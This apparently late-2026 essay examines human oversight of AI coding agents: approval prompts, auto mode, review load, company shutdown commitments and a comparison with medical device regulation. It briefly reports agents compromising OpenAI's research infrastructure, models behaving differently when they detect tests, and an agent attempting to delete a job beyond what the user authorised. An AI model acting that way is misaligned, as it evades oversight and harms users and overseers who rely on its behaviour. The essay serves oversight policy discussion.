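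Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default for individual and small-team plans, and the change began a week later. By comparison, NeoPath needed almost two years to get the FDA's permission for AutoPap to clear a quarter of Pap smears. In late October Anthropic extended the new default to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

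### Decisions that people still examine

The same users who approved 97% of prompts rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. They may have rejected some plans because they preferred another approach, not because the plans were dangerous. But users know what they want better than the agent does, so they can usefully judge a plan even if they cannot assess every command. They are like the physician who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions.

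Developers could also reserve permission prompts for actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a person would have to approve about one action in 125 instead of all of them. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous and every dangerous action were irreversible, about one prompt in 80 would concern a dangerous action, and a reviewer's doubt would justify a refusal much more often. The scheme relies on software to recognise which actions are irreversible, and the 0.8% figure is itself an estimate by Claude.

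### Reviewing more code than before

Programmers are also reviewing more finished work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, and that human developers review the AI's code. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes how this moved one Google team's bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

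*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, so each change received less review time unless reviewers also doubled the time they spent. The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is encouraging, but a firm reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem. A security flaw that a hurried reviewer misses may stay hidden for years, like a cancer missed at screening.

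People still contribute a great deal to AI agents' work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a human to steer or contribute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures measure how much help the agents needed, but not how well people checked the agents' work. A programmer may tell an agent what to do next without ever looking for security flaws in the code it has already written.

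This reason for human involvement could weaken quickly as the agents improve. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

### What developers have promised

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

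In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He demanded that an authorised person always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing whether its most advanced models could undermine human control so far that nobody could reliably direct, modify or shut them down. IT Brief UK reports that Microsoft favours overseeing agents continuously while they are in use instead of reviewing them once before release.

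OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems, and promises to slow or stop work on any that it cannot adequately safeguard. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring and prevention as safeguards. It also states that "humans remain involved" in AI research, but this is a finding about current practice, not a promise that they will stay involved.

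| Policy or statement | Main kind of oversight | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Claude Code | Automated monitoring of actions, with human approval as an option | Anthropic sets the default; users and administrators can choose another |
| Microsoft's draft code | Power to stop | Microsoft |
| Nadella's principle | Power to stop | Each company that adopts it |
| Microsoft's framework | Testing whether people could lose the power to stop | Microsoft |
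| OpenAI on its research | Human decisions about whole systems, and power to stop | OpenAI |
| Google's safety report | Monitoring | Google |

None of these requires a person to approve each action by default. Most also depend on the company that wrote them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It notes that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

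OpenAI has shown that a company can act on such a promise even when this disrupts its own work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it restricted research on a model called Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Stopping one model may therefore do little to slow a developer's work overall.

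### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Approval of coding agents' actions has weakened in ways already seen in medicine. Reviewers stopped reading what they approved, output grew faster than the time available to check it, and a company formally changed the approval rule. Medicine offers less guidance on when such a change is safe, because a general agent is much harder to test than a medical device.

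Researchers could count an AED's mistakes because its task is narrow. A coding agent may correct a spelling error and reorganise a customer database in the same session, and an average error rate across such different actions would be of little use in predicting whether the next one will be a mistake.

Medical researchers also had reference standards, such as biopsies or a panel of expert graders. With agents, the difficult question is often whether the user authorised an action, and no laboratory test can establish what the user meant. One of Anthropic's users asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the computing job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women, while Anthropic's test set has only 52 real cases because somebody first has to catch an agent doing something dangerous.

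Programming is one of the easier tasks to supervise because people can run code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law or finance may take considerable effort. Many coding mistakes are also easy to correct because programmers can restore an earlier version, whereas a missed cancer can become untreatable before anyone finds it. Requiring less approval may therefore be acceptable for agents that edit code but not for agents that move money or give legal advice.

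Frequent updates quickly make evidence about AI agents outdated. Anthropic commissioned a comparison of its agent with OpenAI's, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer. Anthropic said the new version could change the results.

General agents may also behave differently when tested. A defibrillator responds to a given heart trace the same way in a laboratory and a shopping centre, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently in real use, the rule of three no longer gives an upper limit on how often it does harm there, however many tests it passes. Developers therefore also need evidence from real use.

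### Should oversight depend on reliability?

Anthropic argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its experiment supports this. People who have to answer hundreds of prompts stop reading them, and some turn off every check. Requiring fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable would free their attention for plans and irreversible actions, where their review may help. Evidence from medicine supports the same view for narrow tasks, since public defibrillators saved lives without an expert present.

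Deciding what counts as proof is difficult. Medical proposals for staged autonomy give that decision to a regulator, whereas a company that sells agents designs its own tests, sets its own pass mark and profits when the agent passes. Independent testers, such as those Anthropic hired, can help but cannot block a release. The evidence also applies only to particular tasks and versions, while users may trust everything the agent does.

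People should arguably keep the power to choose an agent's task or call it off however reliable the agent becomes, just as a homeowner can dismiss an excellent builder. Reliability is a measure of how well an agent carries out a task and doesn't determine who has the right to make those decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues went further in 2025 and argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk grows with autonomy.

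Always keeping the power to stop an agent also makes practical sense. As calculated earlier, case-by-case approval becomes less worthwhile as a machine improves, but being able to stop the machine still protects against a sudden breakdown and takes much less work on an ordinary day.

Stopping an automated system can also do harm. Tandem's insulin pumps injured people by shutting down over blockages that did not exist, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable. Developers would need to design safe stopping points, and companies would need to decide who may stop a system, since an authorised person can do so for bad reasons.

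Gaube and colleagues argue that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to do something about it. By August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every day worked by the research staff. A researcher who can stop the agents but has no time to follow their work would probably learn of a serious mistake from its consequences. Nadella's principle is therefore of little use without good monitoring, much of which will probably have to come from other AI systems.
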